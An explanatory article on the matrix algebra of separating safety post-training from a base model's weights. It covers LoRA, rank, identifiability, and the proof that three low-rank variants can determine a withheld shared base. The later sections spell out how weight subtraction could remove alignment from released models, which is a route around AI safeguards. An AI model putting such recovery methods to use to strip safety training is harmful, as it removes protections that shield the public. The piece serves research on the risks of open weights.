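# When Safety Training Can Be Mathematically Separated from a Base Model's Weights

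## Base models, safety training and the difference between their weights

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to continue text from a very large collection. During post-training, it learns to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain harmful requests. The base model is the model after pretraining but before post-training. Both stages adjust the same numbers, called weights, so a safety-trained model's weights equal its base model's weights plus a change. Someone who could work out that change, or just the part that concerns safety, could subtract it. Whether this is possible given some of the weights depends partly on matrix algebra and partly on what developers publish.

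### Weights and pretraining

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If a vector $x$ has 4,096 entries and a matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, the product $Wx$ is a new vector of 4,096 entries, each a weighted sum of the old ones. Each layer has several weight matrices. Some belong to the attention mechanism, which carries information between tokens, and others to a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A model with seven billion weights has roughly two hundred of these matrices.

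Pretraining starts with random weights. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm called gradient descent nudges each weight in the direction that makes the actual next token more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek repeated this over more than 32 trillion tokens for the two models of its V4 series. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no fixed role. It may answer a question or follow it with more questions, because both patterns occur on web pages.

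### How post-training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training procedure as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and the network learns to predict the answers. For safety training, the prompts are harmful requests and the answers are refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used this kind of data to train three models that already reasoned well but refused too few harmful requests.

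Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the preferred answer, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy from before this phase. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model strays from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In a safety pair, the preferred answer to a dangerous request might be a refusal and the rejected one a set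 of instructions.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Whatever the method, each weight matrix comes out with the same shape it had before. The update is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta = W - W_0$$

with $W_0$ the matrix before training and $W$ the matrix after it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, compute two kinds of update for five models of the Llama and Qwen families. They get the first by subtracting the base model from the version that the developer aligned, and it reflects training for helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. For the second they fine-tune the base model themselves, using only the safe entries of a dataset called BeaverTails, and subtract again.

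The second update is about safety by construction, but it does not show which part of the developer's own update came from safety training. Each training step depends on the weights left by earlier steps, so refusal data mixed with code and dialogue may move the weights differently than it would alone. The term "the safety update" is therefore ambiguous, even if it is meant to refer to the part of an update due to safety training. One way to define it is as the difference between the weights from two training runs, one on the full mixture and one without the safety data. Developers do not normally publish the run without safety data.

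Safety training is usually mixed with other training. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 after three more weeks of RL aimed mostly at coding and defensive cybersecurity. Compared with the preview version, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose by 13 points to 41%, and its refusal rate on malicious cybersecurity requests rose from 95% to 97%. Those weeks of training produced a single update to the weights, with no labels to show which numbers serve coding and which serve refusals. DeepSeek's recipe for V4 mixes training further. The company trained separate expert models by SFT and RL, then distilled them into one by training a single model to reproduce what the experts had learned.

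Some safety work is not part of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues describe alignment as the only stage of production training that explicitly introduces safety, which is a little too strong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data. Their model was over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities through later fine-tuning than models with post-training safeguards. Such an effect is in the base model's weights, so subtracting the update does not remove it.

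### Rank, singular values and sparsity

Whether anyone can split an update into parts depends on its structure, which a small example makes visible. Suppose training changes a matrix as follows:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&-0.20&0.10\\0.30&0.40&-0.60\\-0.10&0.70&0.20\end{pmatrix}\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&-0.19&0.10\\0.31&0.42&-0.60\\-0.10&0.70&0.20\end{pmatrix}$$

The update is

$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&0.01&0\\0.01&0.02&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

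Five of its nine entries are zero. A matrix with few non-zero entries is sparse, and this one is moderately so.

Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix acts on. In a rank-one matrix every row is a multiple of a single row. Here the first two rows are not multiples of each other and the third is zero, so the rank is 2. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, ordered by size:

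$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.015&0.015&0\\0.015&0.015&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.005&-0.005&0\\-0.005&0.005&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The sizes of the pieces, 0.03 and 0.01, are the singular values. The first piece depends on what the first two coordinates of an input have in common, and the second depends on the difference between them. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, 0.0010. The first piece accounts for 0.0009 of this, or 90%. Keeping only the largest $k$ pieces gives the closest matrix of rank $k$, so dropping the second piece gives the best rank-one approximation. A real update almost never has singular values of exactly zero, so researchers ask how few pieces account for most of the sum of squares.

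Low rank and sparsity are separate properties, so showing that a matrix has one does not support an argument that requires the other. A matrix with 0.01 in every position has rank 1 but no zeros, while a three-by-three matrix with 0.01 down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is sparse but has full rank.

### LoRA

One widespread way of fine-tuning guarantees low rank. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product becomes the update:

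$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns while $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product cannot have a rank above $r$, which the developer fixes in advance. (Xue and Mirzasoleiman write the formula with an extra scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, which $B$ can absorb.)

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072 entries, about 0.8% as many. At rank 1, they have 8,192. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough to teach a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse, although full fine-tuning on the same refusals produced updates of much higher rank.

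After training, the developer can add $BA$ to the original matrix and publish only the sum $W'$. The merged model runs as fast as the original. The update $BA$ still has rank 16 or less, but it typically has no zero entries, and the entries of $W'$ look like those of any other weight matrix.

### What an observer has to work with

Separating safety training from a base model is easiest when both the base and the trained weights are available. Subtracting the base weights from the trained weights gives the update, and the only remaining problem is how to separate the safety training from the rest of it. Outsiders can do this subtraction for DeepSeek V4, whose model card lists a base and a post-trained version at both 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. NVIDIA (2026) dates the larger model's weights to 23 April. Meta also released both versions of the older and much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

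Even here, subtracting the base model's weights may not isolate the training change exactly. DeepSeek stores its base models mostly in an eight-bit number format, but it stores much of each post-trained model, the expert weights, in a four-bit format, which has only sixteen possible values before scaling. A change smaller than the gap between neighbouring values can vanish in rounding, and a slightly larger one can show up as a full step, so the difference between the two files is the training change plus rounding error. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an official release has since replaced the April preview. If that release was trained from the same base, subtracting the base gives the combined effect of every change DeepSeek made in between.

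A harder position is to have several variants, that is, several models that someone fine-tuned from the same starting weights, without the starting weights themselves. Subtracting one variant from another makes the base cancel:

$$W_1 - W_2 = (W_0+\Delta_1)-(W_0+\Delta_2)=\Delta_1-\Delta_2$$

The observer learns how the updates differ but needs an assumption about their structure to learn more. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that low rank can serve as this assumption when the variants come from LoRA.

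Such a calculation could recover the variants' common ancestor, the latest set of weights from which they all descend, which need not be a base model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) lists nine public checkpoints of Llama-3.2-1B: Meta's base model, Meta's instruction-following model, and several versions fine-tuned for purposes such as generating calls to software interfaces. The names of at least two of these fine-tuned versions include the instruction-following model's name. If every variant in a collection descended from that model, the common ancestor would already contain Meta's safety training, and recovering it would remove only the changes made afterwards.

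The last position is to have one trained model and nothing else. The equation $W = W_0 + \Delta$ then has one known matrix and two unknown ones, and any matrix at all can stand in for $\Delta$ so long as $W_0$ makes up the rest. Several of the largest recent releases leave outsiders here:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss, which Fortune (2025) covered at its release in August 2025, came as two sizes of post-trained model. OpenAI had post-trained them by a process similar to the one for its o4-mini.
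- Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model card, offers one post-trained model of 2.8 trillion parameters and mentions no base. The weights appeared on 27 July 2026, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.
- Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a single set of weights with 816 billion parameters. Meta gave it extra safety post-training because the weights would be public.

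Whether a developer publishes base weights can change from one model to the next. Moonshot AI had published a base model for Kimi K2, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Base* is a copy of it. In *base model*, ehartford, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked the company MiniMax for base weights, and MiniMax replied that it had no plan to release them at the moment.

Published training data can provide some information that the weights alone do not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from fully open ones, whose data and code are also public. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a nearly fully open release that includes the SFT mixture and preference pairs. With a suitable starting checkpoint and enough computing power, a researcher could rerun the fine-tuning without the refusals and measure the difference directly.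 On 30 November 2026, the American institute Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with checkpoints from throughout training. Anyone can subtract one of a model's checkpoints from another to see how the weights changed between them.

This kind of openness has become rarer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Developers may also release a base model without its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 selected base-model releases from 17 families and classed 27 as open weights only.

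### Why anyone asks

One motive is scientific. The update contains every change that post-training made to the model's weights, and its safety part, if it has one, would show where refusal comes from and how much of the network it involves.

Another aim is to keep safety training intact. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and Ponkshe and colleagues cite work in which even harmless data had this effect. Engineers have proposed finding the directions in weight space that matter for safety and keeping later updates from disturbing them. This defence depends on those directions not also carrying the model's useful skills.

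The third concerns the risk of releasing weights. Recovering a base model by subtraction matters more when the developer has withheld it, since a malicious user can simply download a public one. Horwitz and colleagues point out that developers who publish only an aligned model implicitly assume that nobody can recover the weights from before alignment. A malicious user could also fine-tune the released model, which doesn't require the base model. The Singapore Consensus says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider such fine-tuning.

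## What it means for the parts of a sum to be identifiable

An observer who downloads a trained weight matrix knows every number in it. If the developer has withheld the base weights, they are identifiable only if those numbers are consistent with a single possible base, rather than with many that fit equally well. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 to separate the difficulty of having too few observations from limits that would remain even with infinitely many, as Basse and Bojinov recount in *A general theory of identification* (2020). Someone with a model's weights faces the second kind of limit, because the file is already complete and downloading it again adds no information.

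### The definition

Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses in economics, gives a short definition: a quantity is identified if the assumptions, together with everything the data could reveal, determine it uniquely. Basse and Bojinov state this in a form that requires no probabilities, which suits weight matrices. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all situations the assumptions allow. A function $\lambda$ gives what an observer would see in each situation, and a function $\theta$ gives what the observer wants to know. Then $\theta$ is identifiable at an observation $\ell$ if, for all situations $s$ and $s'$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

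$$\lambda(s)=\lambda(s')=\ell \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta(s)=\theta(s')$$

For a fine-tuned model, a situation is a pair $(W_0,\Delta)$ of base and update. The observer sees only the sum $W_0+\Delta$ and wants to know $\Delta$. Assumptions remove pairs from $\mathcal{S}$. For example, assuming that the update came from LoRA at rank 16 removes every pair whose $\Delta$ has rank above 16.

When the answer is not unique, the observation may still narrow it down. Economists call the values that remain possible the identified set. In one of Lewbel's examples, a researcher knows the share of their budgets that consumers spend on food but wants to know the share they spend on clothing. If they spend 30% on food, the share for clothing can be anything from 0 to 70%.

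### The ambiguity test

Suppose $C=A+B$, where $A$ and $B$ meet their assumptions. Any other pair with the same sum must have the form $A+M$ and $B-M$ for some non-zero matrix $M$, because whatever one part gains the other loses. The parts are therefore unique, and so identifiable, if every such $M$ breaks at least one assumption. An $M$ that breaks none is called an ambiguity. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, use this argument for sums of a sparse and a low-rank matrix.

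A two-by-two case shows the test at work. An observer sees

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and knows that it is the sum of a matrix $L$ of rank at most 1 and a matrix $D$ that is zero everywhere except perhaps in the top left corner. Three entries of $L$ are then visible in $C$. A two-by-two matrix has rank below 2 only if the products of its two diagonals are equal, so the top left entry of $L$ must be $2\times 2/1=4$:

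$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An ambiguity would have to be zero outside the top left corner, because otherwise $D$ would break its assumption. But changing that corner of $L$ by any amount raises its rank to 2, so the split is unique.

Now suppose the observer knows that $D$ has at most one non-zero entry but not where it is. A 1 in the top left corner is still consistent with the observation, but so are 0.2 in the bottom right and −0.5 in either of the other two positions. The identified set therefore has four members, and the observer cannot tell which is the true $D$.

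Uniqueness can also depend on which matrix turns up. Keep the original assumption, with $D$ confined to the top left, but let the sum be

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Any number in the top left corner of $L$ now gives rank 1, so any amount can move between $L$ and $D$. The assumptions are the same as in the solvable case, but the parts are no longer identifiable. A theorem about real weights therefore needs conditions that exclude such matrices.

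### Algorithms, precision and meaning

Even when the parts of a sum are identifiable, there may be no practical way to find them. Splitting a matrix into sparse and low-rank parts is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method handles every case. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that an efficient program finds the parts under a condition somewhat stricter than their condition for uniqueness.

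The reverse confusion is probably more dangerous, because a program will return an answer whether or not the answer is unique. In the example with four possible splits, a program that looks for the smallest correction would return 0.2 in the bottom right corner. If the true correction was 1 in the top left, the program would run without error and return the wrong matrices, even though their sum matches $C$ perfectly.

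Precision is a separate matter again. Take

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}5&0.02\\0.02&0.0001\end{pmatrix}$$

with $D$ again confined to the top left. The corner of $L$ is $0.02\times 0.02/0.0001=4$, so the split is unique and $D$ contains a 1. If the file's number format rounds 0.0001 up to 0.0002, the same calculation gives 2, and $D$ appears to contain a 3. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, reserve the word "estimable" for problems where a solution exists, is unique and is also stable, so that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer. Identifiability covers only uniqueness. They argue that without stability, estimation is impossible for anyone whose knowledge of the data is less than perfect. Published weights are rounded, sometimes to four bits, so an identifiability theorem for exact matrices may not survive contact with a real file.

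A looser definition allows for some error. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's learned internal representations as nearly identifiable if any two solutions agree to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ after a simple transformation such as a rotation. Real weight updates are only approximately low-rank, so the best we can realistically hope for with weights may be a similar result, that all the acceptable answers lie close together.

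Finally, proving that a component is unique does not show what it represents. The calculation above identifies the part of $C$ confined to the top left corner. Treating this part as the safety update requires a separate reason to believe that safety training changed only that corner. Similarly, a low-rank component of a language model's update could be mathematically unique and still encode something other than safety, such as a habit of answering in bullet points.

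### One trained model on its own

Suppose an observer has one trained matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, and knows that the update came from LoRA at rank 16 or less. The observer cannot identify the update, by the ambiguity test. Any matrix $X$ of rank at most 16 could be the update, with $W-X$ as the base, because the two sum to $W$ and $X$ satisfies the rank limit. The identified set is therefore every matrix of rank at most 16, the same set of candidates the observer had before looking at $W$.

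An assumption about the base could rescue the calculation if it excluded nearly all of these candidates. For instance, a low-rank base with a sparse update would be a problem of the kind that Chandrasekaran and colleagues study. Pretrained matrices generally do not oblige. Gradient descent from a random start leaves hardly any entries at exactly zero, so they are not sparse. Nor are they usually low-rank:

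- Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, measured the singular values of three pretrained models, BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. Some kinds of matrix had a spectrum close to that of random numbers, which have full rank. Deleting small singular values made predictions worse, so they were not just noise.
- *SMoA* (2026) draws on this work to describe pretrained matrices as long-tailed and numerically near full rank.
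- *VeFA* (2025) emphasises how concentrated the spectra are, but in its three models it still took about two-thirds of the directions to capture 99% of the spectral energy. In GPT-2 Medium, whose matrices are at least 1,024 wide, that is nearly 700 directions.

*From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2024) found exceptions in the pretrained Llama 2 7B, where some layers are close to low-rank and others are not. *SLTrain* (2024) describes a way to pretrain models whose weight matrices are each the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one. Structure helps separate an update from the base only when the two have different kinds of structure, so even the SLTrain design would not help with LoRA, whose low-rank update would merge with the low-rank part of the base.

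Subtracting a rank-16 matrix $X$ from a full-rank matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows leaves a rank of at least 4,080. If $X$ is also small, the singular values change very little. Nobody could tell from rank or sparsity that $W-X$ was the wrong base.

A base model has to predict text well, which shrinks the identified set, but not to a single point. This requirement rules out a large random $X$, because subtracting it would wreck the model's predictions. But the trained model $W$ is itself a working language model, so an update of zero passes, and so does any $X$ too small to affect the predictions noticeably. Staats and colleagues found that fine-tuning works mainly on the directions with small singular values. But the later stages of pretraining also store information in those directions, so this finding does not show which part came from which stage. To determine the update, an observer needs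 more information, such as the base itself or further variants of the same model.

### Three things one might want to split

"Separating safety training from the base model" can refer to any of three problems, and solving one does not solve the others.

When the developer publishes the base weights, as DeepSeek did for V4, subtracting them from the final weights gives the update, up to rounding error. *A systematic approach for doing an a priori identifiability study* (2015) calls a parameter relatively identifiable with respect to others if knowing them is enough to determine it, so the update is relatively identifiable with respect to the base.

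**The safety part and the rest of the update.** Here the observer knows $\Delta$ and wants to write it as $S+R$, with $S$ due to safety training and $R$ to everything else. With no further assumptions any matrix can move between them. Assuming that both have low rank is not enough either, as a small case shows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

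All four pieces have rank 1. The singular value decomposition picks the first pair because it requires the pieces to be at right angles to each other. This requirement makes its answer unique, but nothing in gradient descent keeps refusals at right angles to coding skill. It is still an open question whether any property of real updates can make up for the lack of a training run without safety data.

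**Behaviour.** Even a perfect split of the weights might not split what the model does. Take a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, both equal to 1. Safety training raises one weight to 1.2 and other training raises the other to 1.5. The output for an input of 1 is now

$$1.2\times 1.5 = 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1$$

The last term, 0.1, exists only because both changes are present. Subtracting the safety change lowers the output by 0.3, although safety training alone would have raised it by only 0.2. A language model has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, so such interactions could be large or negligible, and finding out which requires experiments.

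### Ambiguities that do no harm

Some quantities are not identifiable and nobody needs them to be. LoRA stores an update as a product $BA$, and the same product has endless factorisations. The matrix $L$ from the earlier example is one case:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

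Any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $G$ turns the factors $B$ and $A$ into $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ without changing their product (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026, *W2T*). Counting dimensions shows the same redundancy. At rank 16, the two factors of a 4,096 by 4,096 update contain 131,072 numbers, but the set of rank-16 matrices of that size has only 130,816 dimensions. The difference is 256, the number of entries in $G$.

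The factors cannot be identified from the update, but the model's computations depend only on their product. Lewbel describes the same situation in economic models where coefficients are "identified up to scale". Doubling all of them changes nothing if another part of the model compensates, so economists fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the first coefficient to 1.

The equivalent convention for LoRA is a canonical form, one standard way to write each update. Han and colleagues obtain it without multiplying out the full matrix. They write $B=Q_BR_B$ and $A^{\top}=Q_AR_A$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The remaining information is in the small $r\times r$ matrix $R_BR_A^{\top}$. Multiplying its left singular vectors by $Q_B$ and its right singular vectors by $Q_A$ gives the singular value decomposition of the whole update. Both factorisations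 in the example above give a singular value of 5 and the direction $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ on each side. The form is still not completely unique, because both directions can change sign together and pieces with equal singular values can mix.

Ignoring this ambiguity can still mislead anyone who compares adapters (trained LoRA updates) by their stored factors. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict an adapter's test performance from its weights, then used them to find adapters trained for similar tasks. Their network, which takes the canonical form as input, scored 65.7 out of 100 on average, while three networks that take the raw factors scored between 24.5 and 27.8. The canonical form may not explain the whole gap, because the designs also differed in other ways and a network built to account for the ambiguity without a canonical form scored 44.0.

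### Absolute and relative identifiability

Two people can agree on an answer and both be wrong. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a representation identifiable in the absolute sense if what a network learns matches the truth, up to a harmless transformation such as reordering or rescaling. In the relative sense, two trained networks only have to match each other. (This is a different use of "relative" from the one about knowing some parameters in advance.)

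Suppose a base model has a weight of 1.0, and two variants have changed it to 1.3 and 1.5. Two analysts who don't have the base model each estimate the original weight by averaging the variants. Both get 1.4, and they would get the same answer each time they repeated the calculation. The estimate is wrong because both variants increased the weight, and averaging leaves whatever their updates have in common in the estimated base. If every variant has learned to refuse the same requests, that common part may include the safety training.

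Nelson and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call agreement between training runs "statistical" identifiability and agreement with the factors that generated the data "structural" identifiability. They could prove statistical identifiability with mild assumptions about the network, but structural identifiability required assumptions about where the data came from. For weights, the corresponding assumptions are about how the variants were trained, and the matrices alone may not be enough to check them.

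## Rank: recovering a shared base from several low-rank variants

A single LoRA-trained matrix is not enough to determine its base. Several variants of the same base narrow the possibilities much further, because a wrong guess about the base would have to be compatible with all of them. Three variants are enough to determine the base if their updates have no directions in common. If all the variants inherited the same safety training, this method cannot remove it, however many variants are available.

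From here on, $W$ stands for the shared starting matrix and $M_i$ for the update of variant $i$, as in the paper by Horwitz and colleagues:

$$W_i = W + M_i,\qquad \text{rank}\,M_i\le r,\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

The observer knows $r$ and every $W_i$, but not $W$ or any $M_i$. By the ambiguity test, a wrong base $W-X$, with $X \neq 0$, fits the observations if every $M_i+X$ still has rank at most $r$.

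### Two variants never suffice

Take two updates of rank one. Each is a column vector times a row vector, $M_1=a_1b_1^{\top}$ and $M_2=a_2b_2^{\top}$. Now build $X$ from the column of one and the row of the other, $X=c\,a_1b_2^{\top}$, with any number $c$:

$$M_1+X=a_1(b_1+c\,b_2)^{\top}\qquad M_2+X=(a_2+c\,a_1)\,b_2^{\top}$$

Both sums are again a column times a row, so both have rank one. The base $W-X$ therefore fits as well as $W$ does for any $c$.

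In three-by-three matrices, let $M_1$ have a single 1 in the top left corner and $M_2$ a single 1 in the centre. Then $X$ has a $c$ in the first row and second column:

$$M_1+X=\begin{pmatrix}1&c&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_2+X=\begin{pmatrix}0&c&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the true base has a 7 in that position, a base with a 2 there fits equally well, because each update can add the missing 5.

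A third variant, whose update has a single 1 in the bottom right corner, removes this freedom:

$$M_3+X=\begin{pmatrix}0&c&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 2 unless $c$ is zero.

The same construction works at any rank. Write $M_1=A_1B_1^{\top}$ and $M_2=A_2B_2^{\top}$, where each factor has $r$ columns. If the factors have full rank, $A_1CB_2^{\top}$ is an ambiguity for every non-zero $r$ by $r$ matrix $C$. Swapping the roles of the two variants gives another family. If the updates have no directions in common, the full set of bases that fit both variants has $2r^2$ dimensions. For rank-16 updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 512 dimensions, compared with 130,816 when only one variant is available. The second variant therefore removes nearly all of the uncertainty, but not all of it.

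### Why three can be enough

The general result follows from an inequality about the rank of a sum. The column space of a matrix is the set of all vectors that sums of multiples of its columns can produce, and the row space is the same thing for rows. Both have as many dimensions as the matrix has rank. For two matrices $A$ and $B$ of the same size, let $c$ be the dimension of the overlap between their column spaces and $d$ that of the overlap between their row spaces. Marsaglia (1964), in *Bounds for the Rank of the Sum of Two Matrices*, proved that

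$$\text{rank}\,A+\text{rank}\,B-c-d\;\le\;\text{rank}(A+B)\;\le\;\text{rank}\,A+\text{rank}\,B-\max(c,d)$$

The ranks therefore add up if and only if both overlaps are zero. Marsaglia and Styan's *When Does Rank(A+B) = Rank(A) + Rank(B)?* (1972) gives a shorter proof of this special case.

Now suppose that three updates have rank exactly $r$ and that their column spaces are jointly independent, meaning that no non-zero vector in one of them is a sum of vectors from the other two. Suppose the same of their row spaces. Let $X$ be an ambiguity of rank $\rho$, and let $c_i$ and $d_i$ be the dimensions of its overlaps with the column and row spaces of $M_i$. Since $M_i+X$ must have rank at most $r$, the left half of the inequality gives

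$$r\;\ge\;\text{rank}(M_i+X)\;\ge\;r+\rho-c_i-d_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i+d_i\ge\rho$$

Adding this up over the three variants gives

$$(c_1+c_2+c_3)+(d_1+d_2+d_3)\ge 3\rho$$

The three column overlaps all lie inside the column space of $X$, which has only $\rho$ dimensions. Because they are jointly independent, their dimensions add up to at most $\rho$. The same is true of the row overlaps, so the left side is at most $2\rho$. This gives $2\rho\ge3\rho$, which is possible only if $\rho=0$. The three variants therefore determine $W$ uniquely.

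With two variants, the same steps give only $2\rho\ge2\rho$, which rules out nothing. The counterexample above uses this gap. A rank-one $X$ has one column direction and one row direction, so it can share its column direction with one update and its row direction with another, but that leaves no direction to match a third.

Joint independence requires $3r$ to be no larger than either dimension of the matrix. At rank 16 and width 4,096, $3r$ is only 48, so three updates in random directions would almost certainly qualify. The exact rank matters because if the observer sets the rank limit even one higher than the true rank of every update, any rank-one matrix can be moved between the base and the updates, and collecting more variants does not help.

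Independence between each pair of updates is not enough either. To show that ranks can add up for every pair in a set but not for the whole set, Marsaglia gave three matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&9\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\4&16\end{pmatrix}$$

If these are the updates, the following $X$ is an ambiguity:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

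Adding it produces

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\3&15\end{pmatrix}$$

which all have rank one. The same $X$ works for every update with rows $(1,x)$ and $(x,x^2)$, so a thousand variants of this pattern would still leave the base open.

### Counting equations

When the updates have a rank above a third of the matrix's width, the three-variant result no longer applies, but counting gives a rough idea of how many variants an observer would need. A $d$ by $k$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(d+k-r)$ free numbers out of $dk$. Requiring $W_i-W$ to have rank $r$ therefore imposes $(d-r)(k-r)$ equations on the $dk$ unknown entries of $W$. For the equations to be at least as many as the unknowns,

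$$n(d-r)(k-r)\ge dk$$

For a square matrix, this becomes $n\ge 1/(1-r/d)^2$. The minimum is 4 variants when the rank is half the width, 100 when it is nine-tenths and 10,000 when it is 99%. At full rank there are no equations. Full fine-tuning places no limit on the rank, and Horwitz and colleagues described recovery from fully fine-tuned models as "the most general and probably hardest case". An observer would need some other structure, or updates that happen to be close to low-rank.

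The condition is necessary generically, but not in every case. With fewer equations than unknowns, a solution can normally move in some direction and still satisfy every equation. An exception is $x^2+y^2=0$, which is one equation in two unknowns but has only one real solution.

The condition is also not sufficient. Two rank-16 variants of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix give about 33 million equations for 17 million unknowns, but 512 dimensions of wrong answers remain because many of the equations are redundant near the true base. Updates of Marsaglia's pattern give one equation each, so four of them match the four unknowns, but they don't determine the base no matter how many are added.

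### What every variant inherits

Suppose now that every update contains the same matrix $S$, so that $M_i=S+N_i$, and that the ranks of $S$ and $N_i$ together stay within the limit $r$. Then for any number $c$,

$$W_i=(W+cS)+\big((1-c)S+N_i\big)$$

The matrix in the second bracket has rank at most $r$ for any $c$, so every $W+cS$ is a possible base, however many variants the observer collects. For example, if safety training raised one weight from 1.3 to 1.5 in every variant, every file contains 1.5, just as it would if pretraining had set the weight to 1.5.

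This does not contradict the three-variant result, because column spaces that all contain the directions of $S$ are not independent. If the individual parts $N_i$ meet the result's conditions and the observer sets the rank limit to their rank, three variants still determine $W+S$. When the variants descend from one safety-trained model, $W+S$ is that model. The method recovers the variants' common ancestor, and whether that is a base model depends on how the developer organised the training.

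A public model family can contain several checkpoints that could be the shared base. *Coopshift* (2026) lists 21 released checkpoints in seven lineages, each with a base model, an SFT version and an aligned version. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the base is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the aligned version was trained with DPO. LoRA variants of the DPO version could be used to recover only that version. The published base is not always an ancestor of the fine-tuned versions. According to its release, the SFT version of SmolLM2 was trained from a checkpoint with a longer context window, whereas the base in the list is a separately published endpoint.

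The order of training therefore matters for a developer who withholds the base. Aligning the model once and then branching it into several products gives every product the same $S$, whereas branching first and aligning each product separately with LoRA exposes the base to this kind of calculation.

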